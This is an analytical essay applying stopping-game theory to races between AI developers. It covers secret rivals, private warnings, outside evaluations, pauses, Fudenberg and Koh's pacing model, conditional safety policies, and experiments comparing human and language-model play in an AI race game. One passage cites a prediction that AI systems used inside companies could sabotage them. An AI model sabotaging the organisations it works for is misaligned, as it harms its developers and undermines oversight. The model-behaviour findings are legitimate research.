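In a race to deploy first, a developer may not know whether it has a rival, because a competitor could be working in secret. De Angelis and Ekström (2019), in *Playing with ghosts in a Dynkin game*, study two players who want the same asset. The first to stop gets a payoff $g(X)$, players who stop at the same time split it, and player $i$ initially assigns probability $p_i$ to the other's existence. De Angelis and Ekström show that an equilibrium in randomised stopping times exists and that the one-player problem determines its boundaries.

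The earlier deployment example shows how this works when both developers are equally suspicious. Deploying at market value $x$ is worth $0.9x-1$. A developer without a rival waits until 2.22, and below that level its value is $V(x)=0.2025x^2$. Now let $p$ be the probability of a rival. In equilibrium, a real rival would have deployed by the time $X$ reaches 2.22, so a developer that waits until then collects only if it was alone all along. Waiting is therefore worth $(1-p)V(x)$. The developer is indifferent between waiting and deploying when

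$$0.9x-1=(1-p)\,0.2025x^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{2.22}{1+\sqrt p}.$$

The stopping boundary is the preemption trigger of 1.11 if a rival certainly exists, and the smooth-fit boundary of 2.22 if there is certainly none. It falls quickly as a rival becomes more likely. A 10% chance of a rival lowers it to 1.69, almost halfway to the preemption trigger.

Continuous fit holds along the whole boundary, because the value of waiting equals the payoff from deploying there. Smooth fit holds only at $p=0$. At $p=0.5$, for example, the boundary is 1.30, where the value has slope 0.26 and the payoff has slope 0.9. Smooth fit still matters indirectly, because it determined $V$.

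The state is now $X$ together with the suspicion $p$, the probability each developer assigns to having a rival. Each time $X$ reaches a new high on the boundary, a developer that exists deploys with some small probability. If no one deploys, $p$ falls just enough to keep $(X, p)$ on the boundary. Two developers that start with $p$ at 50% wait until $X$ reaches 1.30. If $X$ climbs to 1.8 without a deployment, $p$ falls to about 5.5%. If $X$ starts above the boundary, there is some chance of immediate deployment, and if $X$ is so high that a lone developer would deploy, both deploy at once.

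The more suspicious developer is more likely to stop. De Angelis and Ekström find that the less suspicious player stops with only a fraction $p_1/p_2$ of the other's intensity, where $p_1$ is the smaller initial belief and $p_2$ the larger.

A developer waiting to deploy is reassured when nothing happens, because a real competitor would probably have moved. In a race to stop, where a developer hopes for a joint halt, the same silence makes it more pessimistic, because a responsive rival would probably have stopped.

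### Private reasons for leaving

A developer may also know that a rival exists but not know the rival's payoffs. *Exit game with private information* (Kwon and Palczewski, 2022) studies two firms in a declining market, each of which knows what it would receive on leaving but not what the other would. In this model, a firm that has the market to itself never wants to leave. *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Exit Games with Singular Belief Dynamics* (Cao and Palczewski, 2026) drops that restriction, which brings the model closer to the shrinking market of the earlier examples.

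Firms with higher exit values leave sooner, so as time passes without an exit, each firm can rule out the highest exit values its rival might have. Cao and Palczewski build an equilibrium in which a firm leaves when the highest value not yet ruled out falls below its own exit value. The duopoly ends when this belief, rather than $X$, reaches a certain level.

In the shrinking market at $X=0.4$, a developer that would get nothing on leaving will wait, as before, if its rival leaves at a rate of 0.53 a year. A developer that could sell its assets for $1 billion gives up more by waiting and gains less from winning, so it needs a rate of 0.90. The rival leaves at a rate of 0.90 while it could still have such a high exit value, and at 0.53 for the same $X$ once it has stayed long enough to rule that out.

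Cao and Palczewski prove smooth fit for two benchmark problems, one where a firm's rival never leaves and one where the firm is alone in the market. In both, the firm knows its own exit value and has no beliefs to update. Once its rival has left, the surviving firm again uses an ordinary boundary in $X$.

If the survivor can also leave, both firms may abandon the market in finite time. Firms with different exit values may also leave at the same moment, which Cao and Palczewski call clustering. This happens because, as in the earlier example of random stopping, a firm close to the survivor's own exit level will wait only if its rival is about to leave, so the belief can jump. Two AI developers could therefore withdraw on the same day without being identical or having agreed to do so. The model assumes that each firm sees the other's exit immediately, which is reasonable for leaving a market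 but not for ending a research programme.

### Uncertainty about the state

Both developers may see the same data, such as exact revenue, and still not know whether demand is flat or shrinking. De Angelis, Gensbittel and Villeneuve (2019), in *A Dynkin game on assets with incomplete information on the return*, study a buyer and a seller of an option on an asset with one of two possible growth rates. The current price is not enough to decide when to stop, because the path of past prices is also evidence about the growth rate. The paper restores the usual structure by adding a second state variable, the probability $Y$ that growth is slow, so the stopping boundary in price moves with $Y$. It proves that the fit conditions survive this shared uncertainty, since the value function has continuous slopes in both variables, which is stronger than smooth fit in the price alone.

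This kind of learning can be slow. In the model, $Y$ fluctuates with an annual standard deviation of $(\delta/\sigma)Y(1-Y)$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two growth rates and $\sigma$ is the volatility. If the developers think revenue in the earlier examples is equally likely to be flat or shrinking by 10% a year, a year of data typically shifts their estimate by about eight percentage points.

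De Angelis, Palczewski and Smith (2025), in *Martingale theory for Dynkin games with asymmetric information*, show that when players have unequal information, even a zero-sum game has no single value process that both share. Each player has its own, based on what it knows and what it infers about the other's stopping rule. The stopping regions therefore cannot be described in the usual way, as the places where the common value equals one player's payoff or the other's.

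A form of continuous fit still holds for each player separately. A player may stop only when its own value, given its own information, equals what it gets by stopping. De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski (2026) describe this condition in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight*, for a game where one player knows something about the future. They use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies.

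In this game, $X$ moves randomly between 0 and 1. One player pays the other when either stops, and each prefers the other to stop first. The payer knows in advance whether $X$ will end at 0 or 1. If $X$ will end at 1, where stopping is expensive, the payer sometimes stops when $X$ reaches a new high. Each time the payer doesn't stop at a new high, the uninformed player becomes more convinced that $X$ will end at 0 and more willing to stop, as the payer wants.

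The uninformed player's boundary depends on the highest level $X$ has reached. If the payer pays $X$ when it stops first and $\tfrac34X$ when the other player does, then once the peak is above a certain starting level, the uninformed player stops when $X$ has fallen to two thirds of its peak. If neither player had foresight, the same player would have no reason to stop. A developer whose rival has private test results could face a boundary of this form, where the decision to stop at a given capability level depends on how the race got there. But the game is zero-sum, so it doesn't show how private foresight affects developers that could both gain from a joint stop.

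### Private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two labs, each with a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap", where fear of losing their place in the race makes them require too high a level of risk before they act, so even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated action. It also finds that labs undermine trust in shared evidence if they disclose selectively to make a warning look more severe.

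An example with invented numbers shows how much suspected exaggeration can weaken a rival's warning. Suppose danger has a prior probability of 10%, and a warning system goes off in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. A lab whose own system goes off should put the probability of danger at 50%. Now suppose instead that its rival reports a warning, and the lab thinks the rival would report one half the time even when its system is silent. The report then raises the probability only to 16%. If the lab's stopping boundary is a 30% chance of danger, it would stop on its own warning but continue after its rival's, although the two systems are equally good. As a remedy, the ICML paper proposes that a rival should be nearly able to verify the evidence for itself.

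### What AI developers can observe

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review that month, it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A rival that relied on that report would therefore have misjudged the state of the race.

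An outside assessment of this kind could also reveal that a developer had stopped, but only if evaluators repeated it often. If they reported every three months and took a month to publish, news of a stop would take two and a half months to arrive on average. With yearly reports, it would take seven months. Both lags are far too short to sustain an endless race in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but they are long enough for a substantial overshoot, since a three-month lag allows up to eight months of further development.

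Credibility is a harder problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. A rival must therefore trust METR's judgement instead of checking it, and the models of trust and of private warnings both suggest that this weakens the rival's response. Evidence of a stop may be less sensitive than evidence of rapid progress, because a company wouldn't have to explain how its large training runs worked to show that they had ended.

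Product releases are a poor guide to whether a rival has stopped or how far it has got, because developers use models internally before releasing them. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. In October, Anthropic credited an internal Claude model with the core of *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Outsiders learned of these abilities when the companies chose to announce them. A developer with unreleased models could keep launching products for months after it stopped development, or make rapid progress without releasing anything.

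On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

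Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

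Perplexity would give both developers a common, imperfect measurement of $X$, and they could agree on a boundary in it, but it would be much less useful for detecting a stop. If each developer submitted its best model every quarter, the score would stay the same for a developer that had stopped, but also for one that withheld its newest model or made progress mainly through reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right about the incentives, a limit on perplexity would itself shift progress toward reinforcement learning, so an unchanged score would become weaker evidence of a stop over time.

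Of the measures under discussion, Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access comes closest to fast detection. Evaluators inside a company could probably notice within days that it had halted its large training runs. If they could tell its rivals within a week, the overshoot in Fudenberg and Koh's example would average less than three weeks. This access would reveal less about whether a rival that is still developing would stop in response, because the rival has not yet had to make that decision.

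## When a stop can be undone and payoffs depend on more than the current state

Even if AI developers had perfect information about each other, the basic theory would not fit them well, because it assumes that stopping is permanent, and a company can usually resume what it has paused. The theory also assumes two players, finite losses, and payoffs that are continuous functions of a single state.

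### Pausing with the option to restart

If a developer can restart, its payoff from stopping includes the value of coming back later, so a modeller has to solve jointly for that payoff and the value of continuing.

The numerical examples in this section are invented. In the earlier withdrawal example, a developer with revenue of $X$ and costs of $1 billion a year leaves for good when revenue falls to 0.5. Suppose it can instead pause at no cost and restart at a cost of $K$. Its value is $10x-10+A/x$ while it operates and $Bx^2$ while it is paused. At the pausing level, the operating and paused values are equal and have the same slope. At the restarting level, the operating value exceeds the paused value by $K$, and the slopes are again equal. These four conditions determine $A$, $B$ and the two levels.

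| Cost of restarting ($ billion) | Pauses when revenue falls to | Restarts when revenue rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| Cannot restart | 0.50 | Never |

Smooth fit still holds, but at two boundaries. The developer stops sooner when it can undo the stop, because it no longer has to run at a loss to benefit from a possible recovery. Between the boundaries, 0.70 and 1.65, it stays running or stopped, whichever it already was, as in Dixit's model of entry and exit.

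A rival's ability to return also makes outlasting it in a war of attrition less valuable, because the developer that stays has the market to itself only until conditions improve enough for the rival to restart.

Anthropic made several partial stops of this kind in 2026. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was unclear on whether the model was better in practice at finding them. Anthropic ended the restriction on general access to this class of model after about two months. On 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

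On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pause is due to last six weeks and that Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The state in that rule is progress on safety, which a model's market value or capability doesn't capture. The pause covers releases, so development can continue during it. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, although one day's share price is weak evidence of that.

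Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, comes closer than most AI decisions to the final stop of the theory, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw access. Suppose a good release earns $1 billion a year, while a bad one loses $7 billion a year and the developer discovers this after one year. At a discount rate of 0.1, the good release is worth $10 billion. The bad one costs $6.7 billion if the developer can withdraw it and $70 billion if it can't. Releasing the model through the developer's own service is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a bad outcome is below 60%, but publishing the weights is worthwhile only if that chance is below 12.5%.

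### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms pause and resume development at will by choosing a speed between zero and one at every moment. One unit of capability is a year of development at full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed $g$ below one. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and its hazard rate may grow with the firm's distance above it. A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

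They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every state. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races, and the leader decides when, if ever, to slow down so that it can catch up. Tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed $g$. Firms tied above the threshold pause until it reaches them, or race if it is too far behind.

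Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, so profits grow by a net 0.25 a year when both firms race. Let the safety speed be 0.5, the discount rate 0.3 and the hazard above the threshold a constant 0.2. For firms tied at the threshold, the two patterns are worth, per dollar of current annual profit,

$$P=\frac{1}{0.3-0.5\times0.25}\approx5.71,\qquad R=\frac{1}{0.3-0.25+0.2}=4.0.$$

Pacing halves the growth of profits but removes the hazard. The values with and without pacing are equal when the hazard equals the growth that pacing gives up, which is $0.5\times0.25=0.125$ a year.

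When the hazard is above 0.125, both firms would rather that both paced, but they may still race. If a leader slows to the speed of the threshold while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ a year, because the rival keeps eroding its profits at the full rate. The leader therefore prefers to race unless the hazard is above 0.25.

| Hazard | In the example | Markov-perfect equilibria |
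|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.125 | Racing; none in which tied firms pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.125 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 0.25 | Pacing; the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff equals the point of joint preference because either firm can secure the racing value alone. Its rival can't develop faster than it does, so the rival can't erode its profits more quickly or add to the danger. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

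Between the cutoffs, whether a leader should slow down depends on what the rival does next. Suppose a leader at the threshold is one year ahead and the hazard is 0.2. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up in two years. The slowdown is worth 4.64 if both then pace and 3.70 if both then race, compared with 4.0 for racing throughout.

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps because pacing then gives up less growth. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

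Firms can also restrain each other with strategies that depend on history, in which both race forever if either departs from pacing. This threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, and it then sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Under some conditions, both firms can do even better by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold.

### Where the leader slows down

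The leader's stopping boundary is a curve because the leader's decision depends on both its distance above safety and its lead over the follower. With a constant hazard, a leader at or above the threshold either makes way for the follower immediately or races forever. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example with a hazard of 0.2.

| Leader's distance above the threshold (years) | Largest lead at which it makes way (years) |
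|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.62 | 0 |

A large lead discourages a pause because the follower takes longer to catch up and erodes the leader's profits during that time. A large distance above safety also discourages a pause because the danger persists during the wait. If the hazard rises with this distance, a leader may also race for a while and then pause.

Smooth fit fails at the last point in the table. For tied firms at a distance $D$ above the threshold, waiting for safety is worth $2+3.71e^{-D}$ and racing is worth 4. These values are equal at $D=0.62$, where the slope of the value function jumps from −2 to 0. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a kink arises more generally. The kink persists because neither choice takes the firms across the boundary, since pausing moves them down towards safety and racing moves them further up.

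The optimal speed depends on the sum of two effects. Each extra unit of speed raises the value by 0.25 times its current level through growth, and changes it by the slope of the value function through distance. These effects sum to −1 just below 0.62, where a complete pause is best, and to +1 just above it, where full speed is best.

### Capability that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which firms deploy their internal models after a fixed lag $L$. Until then, the models are hidden, earn no profits and create no danger. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond, and keeps the benefit even if the rival then races too. In the example, the gain from racing in secret is too small to break a pacing equilibrium if the lag is below the following limits.

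| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 1.2 years |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy thus matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through evaluators who work inside the company.

The assumption that internal models are harmless is doubtful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) predicts that the risk of sabotage by AI systems will first matter most for systems used extensively inside AI companies. If so, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned the profits. This would make secret racing less tempting, but if a firm did it anyway, the danger would begin sooner.

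### Adjusting the state again and again

When the paced firms reach the safety threshold, they slow down just enough to stay on it. Similar behaviour occurs in singular control problems, where a player adjusts the state slightly each time it reaches a boundary and otherwise leaves it alone.

*Stochastic nonzero-sum games* (De Angelis and Ferrari, 2017) connects games of this kind to stopping games. In its control game, player 1 can only push the state up and player 2 can only push it down. Each unit of pushing carries a cost for the player who pushes and a reward for the other. The functions that set these costs and rewards also set the costs of stopping first and second in a matching stopping game. Suppose the stopping game has an equilibrium in which player 1 stops when the state falls to $a$ and player 2 stops when it rises to $b$. Then the control game has an equilibrium in which player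 1 pushes just enough to keep the state from falling below $a$, and player 2 pushes just enough to keep it from rising above $b$. The two games use slightly different random processes and discount rates.

The slope of a player's value in the control game equals the player's expected cost in the stopping game, up to sign, so each fit condition moves up by one derivative. Continuous fit becomes a condition on the slope. At a player's own boundary, the benefit of moving the state by one unit must equal the cost of moving it. Smooth fit becomes a condition on the curvature. The kink in expected cost at the rival's boundary becomes a jump in the curvature of the value function, which has no kink there.

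The same link exists for one player. Let $X$ be the gap between a developer's capability and what it can supervise, and let $X$ follow a Brownian motion with no drift and a variance rate of 0.2. The gap costs the developer $X^2/2$ a year, through danger if it is positive and lost sales if it is negative. The developer can reduce $X$ at a cost of 10 per unit, and the discount rate is 0.1. If $C(x)$ is its lowest expected cost, the boundary $b$ satisfies

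$$C'(b)=10,\qquad C''(b)=0,$$

which gives $b=2$. In the matching stopping problem, a developer pays a charge of $X$ a year until it pays 10 once to end it. Ordinary continuous fit and smooth fit give the same boundary of 2. That developer acts once when $X$ reaches 2, whereas the first one acts whenever $X$ would otherwise rise above 2.

Repeated adjustment resembles pacing more than a single stop does. But De Angelis and Ferrari's players push in opposite directions, as in their application to a planner and a polluting industry. The closest AI equivalent is a government that slows development and an industry that speeds it up. Modeling two labs that both raise capability would require a different game. De Angelis and Ferrari also caution that the link between control and stopping can fail, with known counterexamples even for one player and simple processes.

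### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can make its promise to slow down depend partly on what its rivals do. Before February 2026, Anthropic had a simpler policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

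The version in force since July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
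| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a capable competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to, because it thinks pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace of development.

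The first commitment is the opposite of the leader's rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their leader slows down when its lead is small and races when its lead is large, because a long wait for the follower would cost too much profit. Anthropic promises to delay when its lead is large, and the promise lapses when the lead is gone. Anthropic would thus give up lead time for safety, whereas a profit-maximising leader would try to keep its lead.

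The second commitment is closer to pacing, because a company following it holds back when its competitors do. If two companies each adopted only this rule, they could both delay or both be negligent without breaking it. The rule also depends on strong evidence about competitors, which companies may not have.

OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, because a rival's careless release can lower OpenAI's release boundary. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions limit how far the boundary can fall. OpenAI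 (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### Safety research and funding

If payoffs depend on the state $X$ alone, the boundary can be a single number. Fudenberg and Koh's model already requires three state variables, one for each firm's capabilities and one for the safety threshold. The threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, which is convenient but unrealistic because safety research needs money and staff, and some of it needs advanced models to study. Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy, that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

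In the example, tied firms above the threshold will wait at most 1.24 years for safety. If a pause halved the speed of safety research, the greatest distance at which they would wait would also halve, from 0.62 to 0.31. So a firm should judge a pause by how much safety work it makes possible.

Funding adds another state variable and sometimes another decision-maker. In the withdrawal example, a developer would choose to leave when revenue fell to 0.5. Suppose its investors stop funding it at 0.75. Continuous fit holds at 0.75 but smooth fit fails, as it does at a rival's boundary, because the developer doesn't choose when funding ends. An analyst who assumed that the developer had chosen to leave would wrongly infer that it had given up too early.

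### Payoffs that jump at a threshold

Smooth fit requires a stopping payoff without jumps. Laws and company policies can make the payoff jump, because a model just above a capability threshold may need costly safeguards that a slightly weaker model doesn't. In earlier examples, the state jumped instead.

In the earlier example, a lone developer pays 1 to deploy a model with a 0.9 chance of working, and waits until the market's value $X$ reaches 2.22. Suppose the law also requires an audit costing 0.5 if the developer deploys when $X$ is above 2. If $X$ rises from below, the developer deploys at exactly 2 to avoid the audit. If $X$ starts slightly above 2, the developer waits for it either to fall back to 2 or to rise to 3.87.

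At 3.87, both fit conditions hold. At 2, the value meets the payoff from deploying, but their slopes differ. The value has a slope of 0.8 just below 2 and 0.33 just above, while the payoff has a slope of 0.9 before dropping by 0.5. Applying smooth fit separately to the payoffs with and without the audit would give boundaries of 3.33 and 2.22, both wrong. The right method is to compare stopping at the threshold with the smooth-fit candidates, then solve again for any region above the threshold. A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to release models just below it.

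A jump in the hazard is easier to handle than a jump in the payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard can jump as soon as the frontier passes the safety threshold. The firms' value stays continuous at the threshold, and under pacing they hold their capability exactly there.

### Losses that profits do not measure

The boundary equations balance gains against expected losses, so both must be finite. Assuming finite losses is reasonable for shareholders, who can lose no more than their investment, but much less reasonable for extinction. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted losses to society.

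A large finite loss is easy to include. Suppose that, in the pacing example, a disaster also costs each firm ten times its current annual profit. Racing from the threshold at hazard $\lambda$ is then worth

$$\frac{1}{0.05+\lambda}-\frac{10\lambda}{0.3+\lambda}.$$

This equals the value of pacing when $\lambda$ is about 0.078, compared with 0.125 before. The calculation shows only what the two developers would jointly prefer, because a fixed loss also changes the equilibrium conditions.

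If disaster counts as an infinite loss and the rival is certain to keep creating danger, every choice has an expected value of minus infinity, so the developer has no best reply. The developer could instead rank choices first by the probability of disaster and then by profit. If it can prevent the disaster, it would then refuse any extra danger, however profitable. But if its rival will race above the safety threshold forever, disaster is certain whatever the developer does, so it chooses by profit alone and races too. A developer that puts survival before profit therefore still needs to influence its rival.

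Discounting raises a separate problem. At a discount rate of 0.1 per year, a disaster in 20 years counts for 14% as much as one today. A company may weigh its finances this way, but the same discount is hard to defend as a measure of how much the later deaths matter.

### More than two players

With three players, the first stop leaves a two-player game that may have several equilibria. The second-stopper payoff $F$ then depends on which equilibrium the remaining players expect, and so does the boundary for the first stop.

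More competitors can strengthen the shared interest in restraint without weakening the temptation to race. Suppose a third identical firm joins the pacing example and each rival erodes a firm's profits at a rate of 0.25. If all three race, the erosion cancels the growth, so joint pacing is better at any positive hazard. But a leader whose rivals will race regardless prefers racing until the hazard exceeds 0.25, as before. The third firm therefore doubles the range of hazards in which firms want joint restraint but may fail to get it.

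Unlike the other players, governments can change the rules for everyone. Amodei proposed legislation in November that would include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A binding limit would replace promises that each company makes conditional on the others. It would apply only where the government could enforce it, so a race between countries would remain.

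### How people and language models play a race

The equilibria above assume that each player finds its best reply. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

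Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reproduced the game with language models and reported its payoffs. Unsafe earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the other player did. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the fraction of its choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser kept its earnings from the rounds without facing this risk.

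Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people chose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 later-round decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the reference case of the fullest models.

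The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the coefficients imply a slight effect in the opposite direction. The experiment didn't assign positions at random, so a player's position partly reflects its earlier choices.

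Imitating the opponent can earn much less than the best reply. Against an opponent that always plays Safe, always playing Safe earns 59 points on average. A single Unsafe choice in the first round raises this to about 97, even at the highest risk. Against an opponent that always plays Unsafe, copying it earns 6.8 points at a maximum risk of 90%. Playing Safe once and Unsafe otherwise earns 16.6, because the player falls just behind and avoids the winner's risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, copying earns 27.2 and is better than falling behind. The best reply differs between the two treatments by only one choice in an average race of nine rounds, so the overall rate of Unsafe play is a poor test of whether people found the best reply.

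People's response to their opponent's last move is more informative. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, that move should matter only through its effect on the current positions and accumulated risks. People may instead have used it to judge what kind of opponent they faced, or to punish and reward. To model either behavior, the state would have to include beliefs or history. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model includes players who copy their opponents, but it fits the data best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

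Pham and colleagues compared 420 records of play by seven language models with 340 from people. People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Among the models, the rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but no single factor predicted its choices well, whereas the opponent's last move best predicted people's choices.

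In the experiments with three to five players, models in last place did not consistently choose Unsafe more often than models in the lead. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading or tied and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position under the ordinary prompt.

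Some of this behaviour may come from mistakes about the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that can't follow the state can't apply a boundary that depends on it, even if its average behaviour looks sensible. These figures don't show how well the other seven models followed the game.

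Neither experiment tests how developers respond to a shared disaster, because the risk falls only on a winner and a cautious loser is safe whatever its rival does. In the races that worry AI developers, losing does not protect a developer from a disaster its rival causes.
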